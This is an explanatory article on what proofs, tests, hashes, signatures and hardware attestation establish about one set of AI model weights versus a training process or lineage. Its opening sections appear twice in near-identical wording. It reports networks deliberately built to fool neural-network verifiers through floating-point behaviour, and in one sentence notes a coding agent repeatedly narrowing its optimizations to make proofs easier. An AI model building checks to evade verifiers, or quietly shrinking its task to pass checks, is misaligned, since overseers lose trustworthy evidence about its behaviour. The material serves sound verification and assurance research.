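# Guarantees about one set of model weights and guarantees about a training process or lineage

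## What does it mean to guarantee a set of weights, a training method or a lineage?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends mostly on a long list of numbers called its weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection between two of the network's units. To produce an output, the program multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple fixed functions, layer after layer. The arrangement of the layers is called the architecture. The architecture and weights together determine the function the network computes, at least in exact arithmetic. Real hardware rounds numbers, and different machines may round them differently.

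People can test a network, audit it or, for some properties, prove something about it mathematically, but each of these methods applies to one particular set of weights. Developers, regulators and users often want to know more broadly that a training method reliably produces safe models, or that a model stays safe after other people have adapted it. A guarantee about one set of weights can be correct even if both of these broader claims are false.

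### Where weights come from and what happens to them

A model learns from data through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights when it makes mistakes, to improve its performance (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved set is a checkpoint. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, lists pre-trained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints and weights of fine-tuned models as separate types, so "the weights of model X" can be ambiguous even inside one company. A weight artifact is one exact, fixed set of weights, stored as one or more files.

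The training procedure is the rule that turns data, starting weights, settings and a random seed into trained weights. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. In fine-tuning, it affects the order of the training batches and the initial values of the parameters, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). Changing only the seed will generally produce different weights.

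Models are usually modified after their initial training. Fine-tuning continues the training on additional data, usually to adapt the model to a task. Quantization rounds the weights so that they can be stored in fewer bits. Pruning removes some of the weights. Merging combines several models, often by averaging their weights, and distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Each of these produces a descendant, and a lineage consists of a checkpoint, all its descendants and the steps that link them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses a narrower definition and counts a model as derived only if it takes over another model's weights. This excludes distilled students, which learn only from the teacher's outputs. For questions of safety, it makes sense to include them, since they learn to do what the teacher does.

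Lineages can be large. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) studies 143 models that trace back to one checkpoint, Qwen 2.5-7B. *Spanner* (2026) counts 3,265,679 models on the public model-sharing site Hugging Face as of November 23, 2026.

### Four claims

Write θ (theta) for a complete set of weights, taken as one long vector. A specification is the exact statement of the property someone wants, including the inputs it covers, and P(θ) is short for "the network with weights θ meets the specification". Four claims are easy to run together:

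- (a) P(θ₀), where θ₀ is one fixed vector of weights.
- (b) Pr[P(A(D, s))] ≥ 1 − δ. Here A is a training procedure, D is randomly drawn training data, s is a random seed and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure.
- (c) P(θ) for every θ in F, where F is a named family, such as all the models that a company sells under one name.
- (d) P(u(θ₀)) for every u in U, where U is a stated set of changes to θ₀, such as "round every weight to 8 bits" or "any fine-tuning that moves no weight by more than 0.001".

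P(θ) usually contains its own "for every", because it requires the output to stay within some bound for every input in some range. I suspect much of the confusion starts here.

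## What does it mean to guarantee a set of weights, a training method or a lineage?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. To produce an output, the program multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple fixed functions, layer after layer. The arrangement of the layers is called the architecture. The architecture and weights together determine the function the network computes, apart from rounding, which can differ between machines.

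People can test a network, audit it or, for some properties, prove something about it mathematically. All three apply to one particular set of weights. Developers, regulators and users often want broader assurance that a training method reliably produces safe models, or that a model stays safe after other people adapt it. A guarantee about one set of weights can be correct even if both of these broader claims are false.

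### Where weights come from and what happens to them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights when it makes mistakes, to improve its performance. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, lists pre-trained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints and weights of fine-tuned models as separate types. "The weights of model X" can therefore be ambiguous, even inside one company. A weight artifact is one exact, fixed set of weights, stored as one or more files.

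The training procedure is the rule that turns data, starting weights, settings and a random seed into trained weights. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. In fine-tuning, it affects the order of the training batches and the initial values of the parameters, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). Changing only the seed will generally produce different weights.

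Most models change again after their first training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on additional data, usually to suit it to some task. Quantization rounds the weights so that they can be stored with fewer bits, and pruning removes some weights. Merging combines several models, often by averaging their weights, and distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Each of these methods produces a descendant. A lineage is a checkpoint, all its descendants and the steps that link them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, which excludes distilled students. For questions of safety it makes sense to include them, since a student learns to imitate what its teacher does.

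Lineages can be large. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) studies 143 models from a family that traces back to a single checkpoint, Qwen 2.5-7B. *Spanner* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, held 3,265,679 models on November 23, 2026.

### Four claims

Write θ (theta) for a complete set of weights, taken as one long vector. A specification is the exact statement of the property someone wants, including the inputs it covers, and P(θ) is short for "the network with weights θ meets the specification". Four claims are easy to run together:

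- (a) P(θ₀), where θ₀ is one fixed vector of weights.
- (b) Pr[P(A(D, s))] ≥ 1 − δ. Here A is a training procedure, D is randomly drawn training data, s is a random seed and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure.
- (c) P(θ) for every θ in F, where F is a named family, such as all the models that a company sells under one name.
- (d) P(u(θ₀)) for every u in U, where U is a stated set of changes to θ₀, such as "round every weight to 8 bits" or "any fine-tuning that moves no weight by more than 0.001".

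P(θ) is usually the claim that, for every input in some range, the output stays within some bound. Much of the confusion probably arises because a proof that covers infinitely many inputs seems general, even though it applies to only a single θ.

Formally, (d) is a special case of (c) in which F is the set of all models that the changes in U can produce. In practice, they differ in how people specify the members of F. Someone with a finite list of models can check them one by one, but a set of changes also covers models that nobody has made yet. If users can apply one change after another, U must also include those sequences of changes.

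The strength of (d) depends entirely on U. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) write an update as a vector added to θ, and they call an update mechanism safe only if the result meets the requirement for every dataset the mechanism might receive. These include the empty dataset, so the starting weights must already meet the requirement. They also point out that a certified region of weights containing only θ₀ is trivially valid but useless, because it forbids every update.

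### A model with two weights

Take f(x) = wx + b, with inputs x from 0 to 1. Training has ended at w = 0.66 and b = 0.26, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 0.95.

A straight line over an interval is highest at one of its ends. The output is b = 0.26 at x = 0 and w + b = 0.92 at x = 1, so the maximum is 0.92 and P holds. By the same argument, P holds for any weights w and b exactly when b and w + b are both at most 0.95.

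If we now quantize the model by rounding both weights to one decimal, we get w = 0.7 and b = 0.3. The maximum becomes 1.00, and P fails. The proof was correct, but rounding moved each weight up by 0.04, which raised the output at x = 1 by 0.08, more than the margin of 0.03. The rounded model breaks the limit only for x above roughly 0.93, so re-testing it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 would not have revealed the failure.

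Rounding *down* to one decimal instead gives 0.6 and 0.2, with a maximum of 0.80, and P still holds. "Quantized to one decimal" therefore describes the change too loosely to support a guarantee.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Suppose the owner trains the original model on one further example, with input 0.5 and desired output 0.9. The model currently outputs 0.59 for that input. One step of gradient descent (the standard training step, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error) on the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, moves the weights to w = 0.691 and b = 0.322. The output at x = 1 is now 1.013, which violates the specification even though the training example was within the limit.

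The same thing happens when real networks are rounded. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner show in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that a specification can hold for a network over the real numbers and fail for its quantized version, or the reverse.

The toy model's guarantee extends to nearby weights, because small changes to the weights make small changes to the function. If neither weight moves by more than 0.015, then w + b stays at or below 0.95. That is a true claim of form (d), with its U stated. It covers rounding to two decimals, which moves a weight by at most 0.005, but not rounding to one decimal. Extending the guarantee took an extra argument about how far the output can move when the weights do, and that argument is much harder to supply for a model with millions of interacting weights.

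### What follows from what

The rounding example shows that (a) does not imply (d). If the original and rounded models belong to one family, it also shows that (a) does not imply (c). Nor does (a) imply (b). A training procedure could end at (0.66, 0.26) for half of all seeds and at (0.7, 0.3) for the other half. The proof about the first vector would still hold, but the procedure would fail half the time.

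In the other direction, suppose a procedure gives a model with P in 99% of runs. The model that a company deploys may still come from a run that failed. This can become much more likely if developers train several models and keep the one with the best score. If models that lack P score higher than those that have it, then after 100 independent runs the chance that the kept model lacks P is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The original claim about the procedure is still true, but training 100 models and keeping the best is a different procedure and needs its own guarantee.

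Checking every member of a family also doesn't guarantee that a combination of them will meet the specification. For example, suppose a two-layer model, f(x) = v·w·x, has the same limit of 0.95. The model with v = 2 and w = 0 always outputs 0, as does the model with v = 0 and w = 2, so both meet the specification. Averaging their weights gives a model with v = 1 and w = 1, which outputs 1 at x = 1 and so exceeds the limit.

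Statisticians make a distinction similar to the one between (a) and (b). Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish how well an algorithm performs from how well one fitted model performs, and observe that researchers often treat the two questions as interchangeable. For example, they might claim that logistic regression does well on a problem based on the score of a single fitted model. Luo and Barber define the algorithm's risk as the average of the fitted model's risk over random training data and a random seed. Even knowing this average is weaker than (b), because an average error rate of 1% is compatible with one run in ten having an error rate of 10% and the rest having none.

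The spread in safety scores between runs can be large enough to change whether a model passes a test. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small language models five times each, changing only the random seed. They gave each model 440 unsafe instructions and measured the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a version of Llama with about a billion weights, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across runs. Some of that spread comes from the models sampling their words at random. Still, if a model had to score below 0.80 to pass, one run would have produced a model that passed and another a model that failed.

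Ordinary accuracy also varies with the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports marked differences across five seeds on many standard language tasks. It finds no seed that is reliably better than the others, so developers can't count on a better result by choosing a particular seed in advance.

### Why a design argument does not carry over

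Engineers routinely change ordinary software without redoing their whole safety argument, because someone put the safety-relevant part there on purpose and knows what it depends on. Suppose a programmer had written the toy model as "compute wx + b, and if the result is above 0.95, output 0.95". Then the specification would hold for *every* w and b. Rounding and fine-tuning could make the model worse in other ways, but they could not push its output above 0.95 unless someone removed the cap.

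The original toy model has no cap. It stays under 0.95 because training happened to stop at two numbers whose sum is 0.92. Nobody chose those numbers to stay under the limit, and no part of the model enforces it. Most of the properties people want from a large trained network likewise come from training, with no component that enforces them. A cap on a number is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write a comparable component for "does not help with a cyberattack", so developers train for the behavior and then examine the resulting weights. When the weights change, nothing in the design ensures that the behavior remains, so the evidence has to come from a new check or from a proof that covered the change in advance.

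### One compiled program, or the compiler

Software engineers faced a similar problem with compilers, which translate human-readable source code into machine code. A proof about the source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler introduces a bug. One remedy is to prove something about the compiled program, which corresponds to (a), and another is to prove something about the compiler.

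*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) states the second option exactly. Here S is a source program, C is compiled code, and S ≈ C means that C preserves the meaning of S. A compiler is verified if it comes with a formal proof that, for all S and C, S ≈ C whenever the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error. This is stronger than (b) because it holds for every such compilation, with no δ allowed.

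Leroy also describes a middle way, in which the compiler stays unproved but a separate program, the validator, checks each compiled program against its source. If the validator is proved never to approve a bad translation, the compiler and validator together count as a verified compiler. When the check fails, the system reports an error or, for an optimization step, keeps the code from before that step.

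The same construction works for training. We can add a sound check of P, one that never passes a model lacking P, to an unreliable training procedure and discard every model that fails. Every model the combined procedure outputs then has P, however bad the original procedure is. But it may output no models. Leroy notes that a compiler that always reports an error is also verified, although useless.

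A system that checks each output often takes less effort to build than one proven correct for all outputs. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, had an AI coding agent build three compiler optimizations both ways. The versions with a once-and-for-all proof took roughly ten times the effort, or about four times after counting work on the shared checker. The agent also repeatedly tried to narrow what the optimizations did, to make the proofs easier. But the checker has to run on every output, and for these simple optimizations checking took longer than optimizing.

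The operating-system kernel seL4 has machine-checked proofs that reach down to the binary code, but Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 is not the same as having a verified kernel. The proofs apply to particular build configurations. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists them, and none accounts for debugging interfaces or the kernel's startup at boot. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool also verifies the compiler's output on some processor types, provided that the user builds the kernel with the right settings. A hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, lets users of kernels or weights check whether their file is the one the proof was about.

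The comparison with compilers is limited because training data do not define a correct model, whereas every source program defines what its compiled version must do. Two sets of weights can fit the same data equally well and behave differently on all other inputs, and the data do not determine which is correct. A check on a trained model can therefore only test the specification that somebody wrote down.

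## What can be proved about one fixed set of weights?

A proof of claim (a), P(θ₀), needs a specification that leaves nothing to judgment. The most common one is for classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into labeled classes. It requires the classifier to give the same label to one chosen input x\* and to every input whose numbers each differ from those of x\* by at most a small distance ε (epsilon). Researchers call this property local robustness because it covers only inputs near x\*.

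A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. With two labels, the specification is therefore that the margin, the right label's score minus the other label's score, stays above zero throughout the neighborhood. Testing can't establish this because there are far too many inputs to try, so programs called verifiers work with whole ranges of inputs instead.

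### Intervals through a small network

Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a network with two inputs and two such units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the score for label A
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the score for label B

At x\* = (0.6, 0.7) the scores are 1.3 and 0, so the label is A. With ε = 0.4, x₁ can range from 0.2 to 1.0 and x₂ from 0.3 to 1.1.

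Interval bound propagation pushes these ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 2.1, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.9 and 0.7, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.7. The margin h₁ − h₂ is then at least 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and at most 2.1. (The same method works with intervals over weights instead of inputs, which matters for proofs about updates.)

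This result leaves the question open because the range includes negative margins. No input gives a margin of −0.2, though, since that would require x₁ = 0.2 in the first unit and x₁ = 1.0 in the second. Both units receive the same x₁, but plain intervals don't keep track of that.

Branch and bound recovers it by cutting the problem into pieces. If x₁ is between 0.2 and 0.6, then h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so the margin is at least 0.2. If x₁ is between 0.6 and 1.0, then h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 0.7, so the margin is again at least 0.2. The two pieces cover the whole neighborhood, so the specification holds. If one piece had remained undecided, we would have cut it again. In larger networks, verifiers often split on a ReLU unit instead, treating "its input is positive" and "its input is negative" as separate cases. Each split can double the number of pieces, so hard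 cases take a long time.

Sometimes the specification is false. With ε = 0.8 the neighborhood includes the point (0.6, −0.1), where the scores are 0.5 and 0.7 and the label is B. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network once.

The strongest verifiers start by carrying formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the network, rather than plain intervals, so that shared inputs can cancel. In the example with ε = 0.4, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ throughout the neighborhood. The graph of ReLU between −0.9 and 0.7 lies on or below the line joining its endpoints, which gives h₂ ≤ 0.4375(x₁ − x₂ + 0.9). Subtracting this bound from h₁ shows that the margin is at least 0.5625x₁ + 1.4375x₂ − 0.39375. This is smallest at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.15. So this method proves the specification without any cuts, though its bound is still below the true minimum of 0.5.

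A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the specification holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the specification holds (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete, as the −0.2 showed. Branch and bound can make it complete, given enough time. A "true" is worth relying on only if the verifier is sound. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "true" is complete, and so is one that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none.

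### How far verifiers reach in 2026

Each year, developers of verifiers compete on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, which had 13 tools. Its main track contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 specifications and refuting 1,182.

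That percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the instances involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN decided all of these instances. Excluding them lowers the percentage to 91%. The table gives its results on six of the 24 sets of problems in the main track.

| Networks | Number of parameters | What the specification requires | Decided |
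|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Variants of a sentence all get the "positive" label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys one of ten rules | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions break physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label alone | 123 of 200 |
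| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label alone | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one, several or all pixels leave the label alone | 18 of 18 |

Other specifications in the competition require an output to rise when an input rises, or a controller to keep a simulated quadrotor stable.

A network's size alone doesn't predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the biggest of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 instance. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, combine more kinds of nonlinear operation, and each is harder to bound tightly than a ReLU. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Language models have billions of weights, and nobody has a formula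 for most of what people want from them.

The sentence classifiers show how little a proof can cover. Their designers had chatbot safety in mind, and one of the two networks recognizes when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof concerns only the small network that takes this list as input. Each specification covers a box of such lists, drawn around variants of one sentence that the designers generated, and does not cover a rephrasing that falls outside the box. Even with this narrow scope, 662 of the 1,080 specifications turned out to be false.

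The field is moving quickly. Eight teams entered the 2025 round, and its main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new program that two researchers made in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It decided 3,108 instances with no recorded errors.

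Verifiers have bugs, so a program may be unsound even when its method is sound. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, because for most instances nobody knows the right answer. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool that finished tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 instances, far more than the winner. This may be real progress, but the benchmark's designers removed most instances with known counterexamples and warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

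Some problem sets now contain counterexamples that the designers planted. A more thorough remedy, which the organizers call a longer-term goal, would be to require a certificate with every "true" answer. A small independent program could then check the certificate, so it would matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

### Proofs about accuracy over all inputs

Local robustness describes how a model behaves near one input, but a user may care more about how often the model is right overall. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, we can prove the model's accuracy by running it on every input and counting the correct answers. This becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows, so the challenge is to prove a good bound on accuracy with much less computation.

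*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for a very small transformer, which reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The transformer has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

Their shortcut came from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. They analyzed one copy and found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight (its "attention") as the next smaller number, then copies whatever it attends to most. They also proved that, for any transformer of this shape, checking certain simpler sequences is enough to show that the model is right on a given sequence. The simpler sequences have the same largest and last numbers as the original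 and at most three distinct numbers. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. The program also assumes the least favorable order of the numbers in each case. It then needs about 2²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly four million times fewer than the 2⁴⁷ needed to try every sequence.

The proved accuracy averaged 95.3% across the 151 copies, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. Proofs that used less computation gave weaker bounds. One that used about 2²¹ operations proved 70.2% accuracy on average, and some proved almost nothing.

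Each of these proofs has two parts. One is a mathematical argument, written once, that a program never returns a number above the true accuracy of *any* model with this architecture. The other is a record of running that program on one model's weights. If someone replaces the weights, for example by training from a new seed, the argument still holds, but they must run the program again, as with Leroy's validator for compilers. The new number may be lower, but it still won't exceed the new model's true accuracy.

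The strategy was guaranteed to give valid bounds for all 151 copies, but the usefulness of those bounds was an empirical finding. The researchers had closely studied the internals of only one copy, and the others turned out to work the same way. They also tried their approach on 604 other models that pick the largest of a different number of inputs.

Copies don't always resemble each other so closely. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. Their program ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained models and a lower bound for the rest. A low bound may mean that the model is inaccurate, or that it works differently from the explanation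 behind the program. Explanations of the same kind of network from earlier research gave no useful bounds.

Scaling this up has proved difficult. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims for bounds on one part of a network in time proportional to its number of weights, by showing that this part approximates an integral. But people had to work out each such proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the process. A crosscoder is a second, learned model that describes the activity in many layers of a network through one shared set of features. The proof follows this description through the network and adds up how far it could stray from the real computation:

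error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

K is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference in its input. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an early error could grow 1,024-fold. The method gave a meaningful bound within a single layer of a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, but its bound for the whole model was vacuous, meaning it ruled nothing out.

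Gross and colleagues had met the same obstacle in their one-layer model. When they approximated several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. In practice such errors mostly cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why they cancel.

### The function on paper and the function on the machine

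Most of these methods treat a network as a function of real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, so they round after almost every step. Szász and colleagues distinguish the theoretical network from the deployed one, which includes the number format, the hardware and the order of operations. They argue that verifiers have been proving properties of the theoretical network when they should be proving properties of the deployed one.

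The order matters because rounding can make a sum depend on it. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation, and rounding down gives 2⁵³. Hence:

- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1

A network's computation consists largely of long sums. Graphics chips split these sums among many processors, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. It can even vary from run to run.

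Good verifiers allow for rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting interval contains the exact real-number result, which makes the verifier theoretically sound. Practical soundness requires the interval to contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Suppose the verifier follows the second order above. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only 1 and misses the 0 that a machine using the first order outputs. If the verifier follows the first order instead, its interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains both results.

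Szász and colleagues prove that in any environment that permits every order of addition and uses standard floating-point arithmetic, the verifier's interval misses a possible output for some order and input. They also prove that a lower bound is safe if the verifier follows the order that makes the deployed result smallest. But sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce that order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard, which would mean that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

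They then tested eight well-known verifiers, some in several configurations, on four digit-recognition networks that they had built to behave differently in different environments. Every configuration missed the changed behavior in two of the four networks. One of these two had an accuracy of 98.11% in one number format and 0.11% in the other. The other misbehaves only when numbers are added in one of a few orders, and it did not misbehave in any of the eight environments they tried. The verifiers that failed included β-CROWN, a core component of the 2026 competition's winner.

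A small change in the environment can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. With the same library and graphics chip, the easiest network, which all the verifiers caught, classified 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time.

These networks were built to deceive the verifier, so the results matter most to someone who has to verify a model from an untrusted supplier. For an honestly trained model, the danger is smaller but real. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images that a network misclassified when run on ordinary software, although a verifier had declared the network robust around them. They didn't change the trained weights, but they had to adjust the brightness of each starting image until the network was within about a ten-millionth of failing the specification. A proof with a margin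 well above the possible rounding error would avoid this problem, provided someone has bounded that error for the machine running the network.

The 2026 competition handles the issue by convention. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organizers now check counterexamples with fixed versions of the software, though no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation.

One way to close the gap is to use fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding them in any order gives the same exact result, unless a sum is too large for the format. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the rounding error has a known limit. Jia and Rinard also point to quantized networks as a solution. However, the proof must then be about the quantized model, which may be less accurate than the original.

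Alternatively, the developer can keep floating-point numbers and fix the order of operations. If the verifier follows the same order, format and rounding rules as the deployed network, interval bound propagation is practically sound. This probably reduces speed somewhat, since parallel chips are fast partly because they can rearrange sums. It also narrows the claim. Szász and colleagues stress that the verifier must account for every detail of the environment, so a new graphics chip, library version or batch size can require a new proof even when the weights have not changed.

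## What do a hash, a signature and a hardware attestation tie a claim to?

A proof of P(θ₀) helps other people only if they can tell whether the model in front of them is θ₀. If they have the file, they can check with a hash, usually SHA-256, a public algorithm that turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different result. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Finding a second file with the same hash by trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. So if an auditor publishes the hash of the file they checked, other people can hash their own file, and a match means the two files are identical.

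Checking a downloaded model against a published hash works only if the hash is genuine. An attacker who replaces a model on a website can usually also replace the hash posted next to it.

### From many files to one signature

A language model usually comes as many files. The weights may take up dozens of them, a configuration file describes the architecture, and a tokenizer cuts text into the units the model reads. A manifest lists all these files with the hash of each. Hashing the manifest gives one short number that depends on every file.

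A Merkle tree also produces a single number, and it lets people check one piece of a file without having the rest. For example, we can cut a large file into eight pieces and hash each one. We then hash the eight results in pairs to get four, hash those in pairs to get two, and hash the last two together to get the root. To show that piece 3 belongs to this root, we supply three hashes: that of piece 4, the joint hash of pieces 1 and 2, and the joint hash of pieces 5 to 8. The checker hashes piece 3, combines it with these three and compares the result with the root. If the file had a million pieces, we would need to supply only 20 hashes to check one of them.

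A digital signature ties the manifest to a person or organization. The signer creates it with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. An attacker who replaces the model now also needs the private key to produce a valid signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a standard way of doing this. Its signing tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explain in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that, before the tool, nothing showed whether a model on a public hub matched what its creators had meant to release. In June the group named the signature format OMS, for OpenSSF Model Signing. According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, an OMS file contains a manifest and a signature over the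 whole manifest, which can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing the whole list of files instead of each file. With separate signatures, someone could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of files separately. It also suggests computing a root hash, so that other documents can refer to the model by a single number.

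Private keys can leak, and an insider can misuse them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the project's own open-source signing system as a remedy. The computer that trains the model proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, which leaves little for a thief to steal. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. A company that monitors the log can detect models that a rogue insider releases in its name, although Sigstore presents the log as a way to stop such releases.

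The user also has to specify whose signature they expect, because an attacker could sign a malicious model under their own name and the signature would be valid. IBM's *signature verification* instructions for its Granite models include the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com in the command. The command skips two version-control items, so the check covers everything else in the folder. NVIDIA has shipped an OMS signature with every model in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI.

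### What a valid signature establishes

If the check succeeds, the user knows that someone with the expected identity signed a list of exactly these files, and that the files have not changed since. CoSAI points out that this does not guarantee the model's performance, fairness or robustness.

People can also sign broader claims. CoSAI distinguishes claims that a model has a certain hash, that it came from a certain process with certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. Each ends with "as attested by identity A". Checking the signature confirms that A made the claim, but users still have to decide whether to believe A. If the claim turns out to be false, they can stop trusting A, but they may have relied on the claim for months by then.

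When A signed also matters. An insider could alter a model after training but before the company publishes it, and a signature added at publication would then cover the altered files. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

People who use a model over the internet never receive its files, so they can't hash them. The company could publish the hash of one model and run another.

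A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area inside a computer that can help here. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, list its three main properties. Software outside the enclave, including the operating system, cannot read or change what happens inside. The enclave's memory is encrypted. And the hardware can prove to a distant user which program the enclave is running, which is called remote attestation. The user sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the hardware returns the signature

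σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

made with a secret key that the hardware protects. The user checks σ with the matching public key and compares the code's hash with that of the program they expected. The nonce prevents anyone from passing off an old signature as a new one.

This identifies the program but says nothing about a model. For that, the program has to hash the model and include the hash in what the hardware signs. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a program that does this. They had in mind a developer who won't reveal the weights and an auditor who won't reveal the test questions, since the developer could train on them. The audit runs as follows:

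1. An enclave starts from a public program and creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs the public key together with measurements of the program, so the developer and auditor can check where they are sending their secrets.
2. The developer encrypts the model so that only the enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything. It runs the test in a sealed-off compartment, so that malicious code in the model or test cannot interfere with the rest of the program.
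4. The enclave publishes the overall result in a public log, with a signed statement that joins it to the hash of the model and the hash of the audit. Then it shuts down.

When someone wants to use the model, another enclave fetches the signed statements from the log, loads the model and hashes it. If the hash is wrong, the enclave stops. Otherwise it runs the model on the user's prompt and returns a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

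An attestation covers only what the program includes in the signed message. For example, the published pseudocode for step 4 signs the two hashes but not the result. This is presumably a mistake, since the text describes the result as part of the statement.

### The attested step from a model to its quantized version

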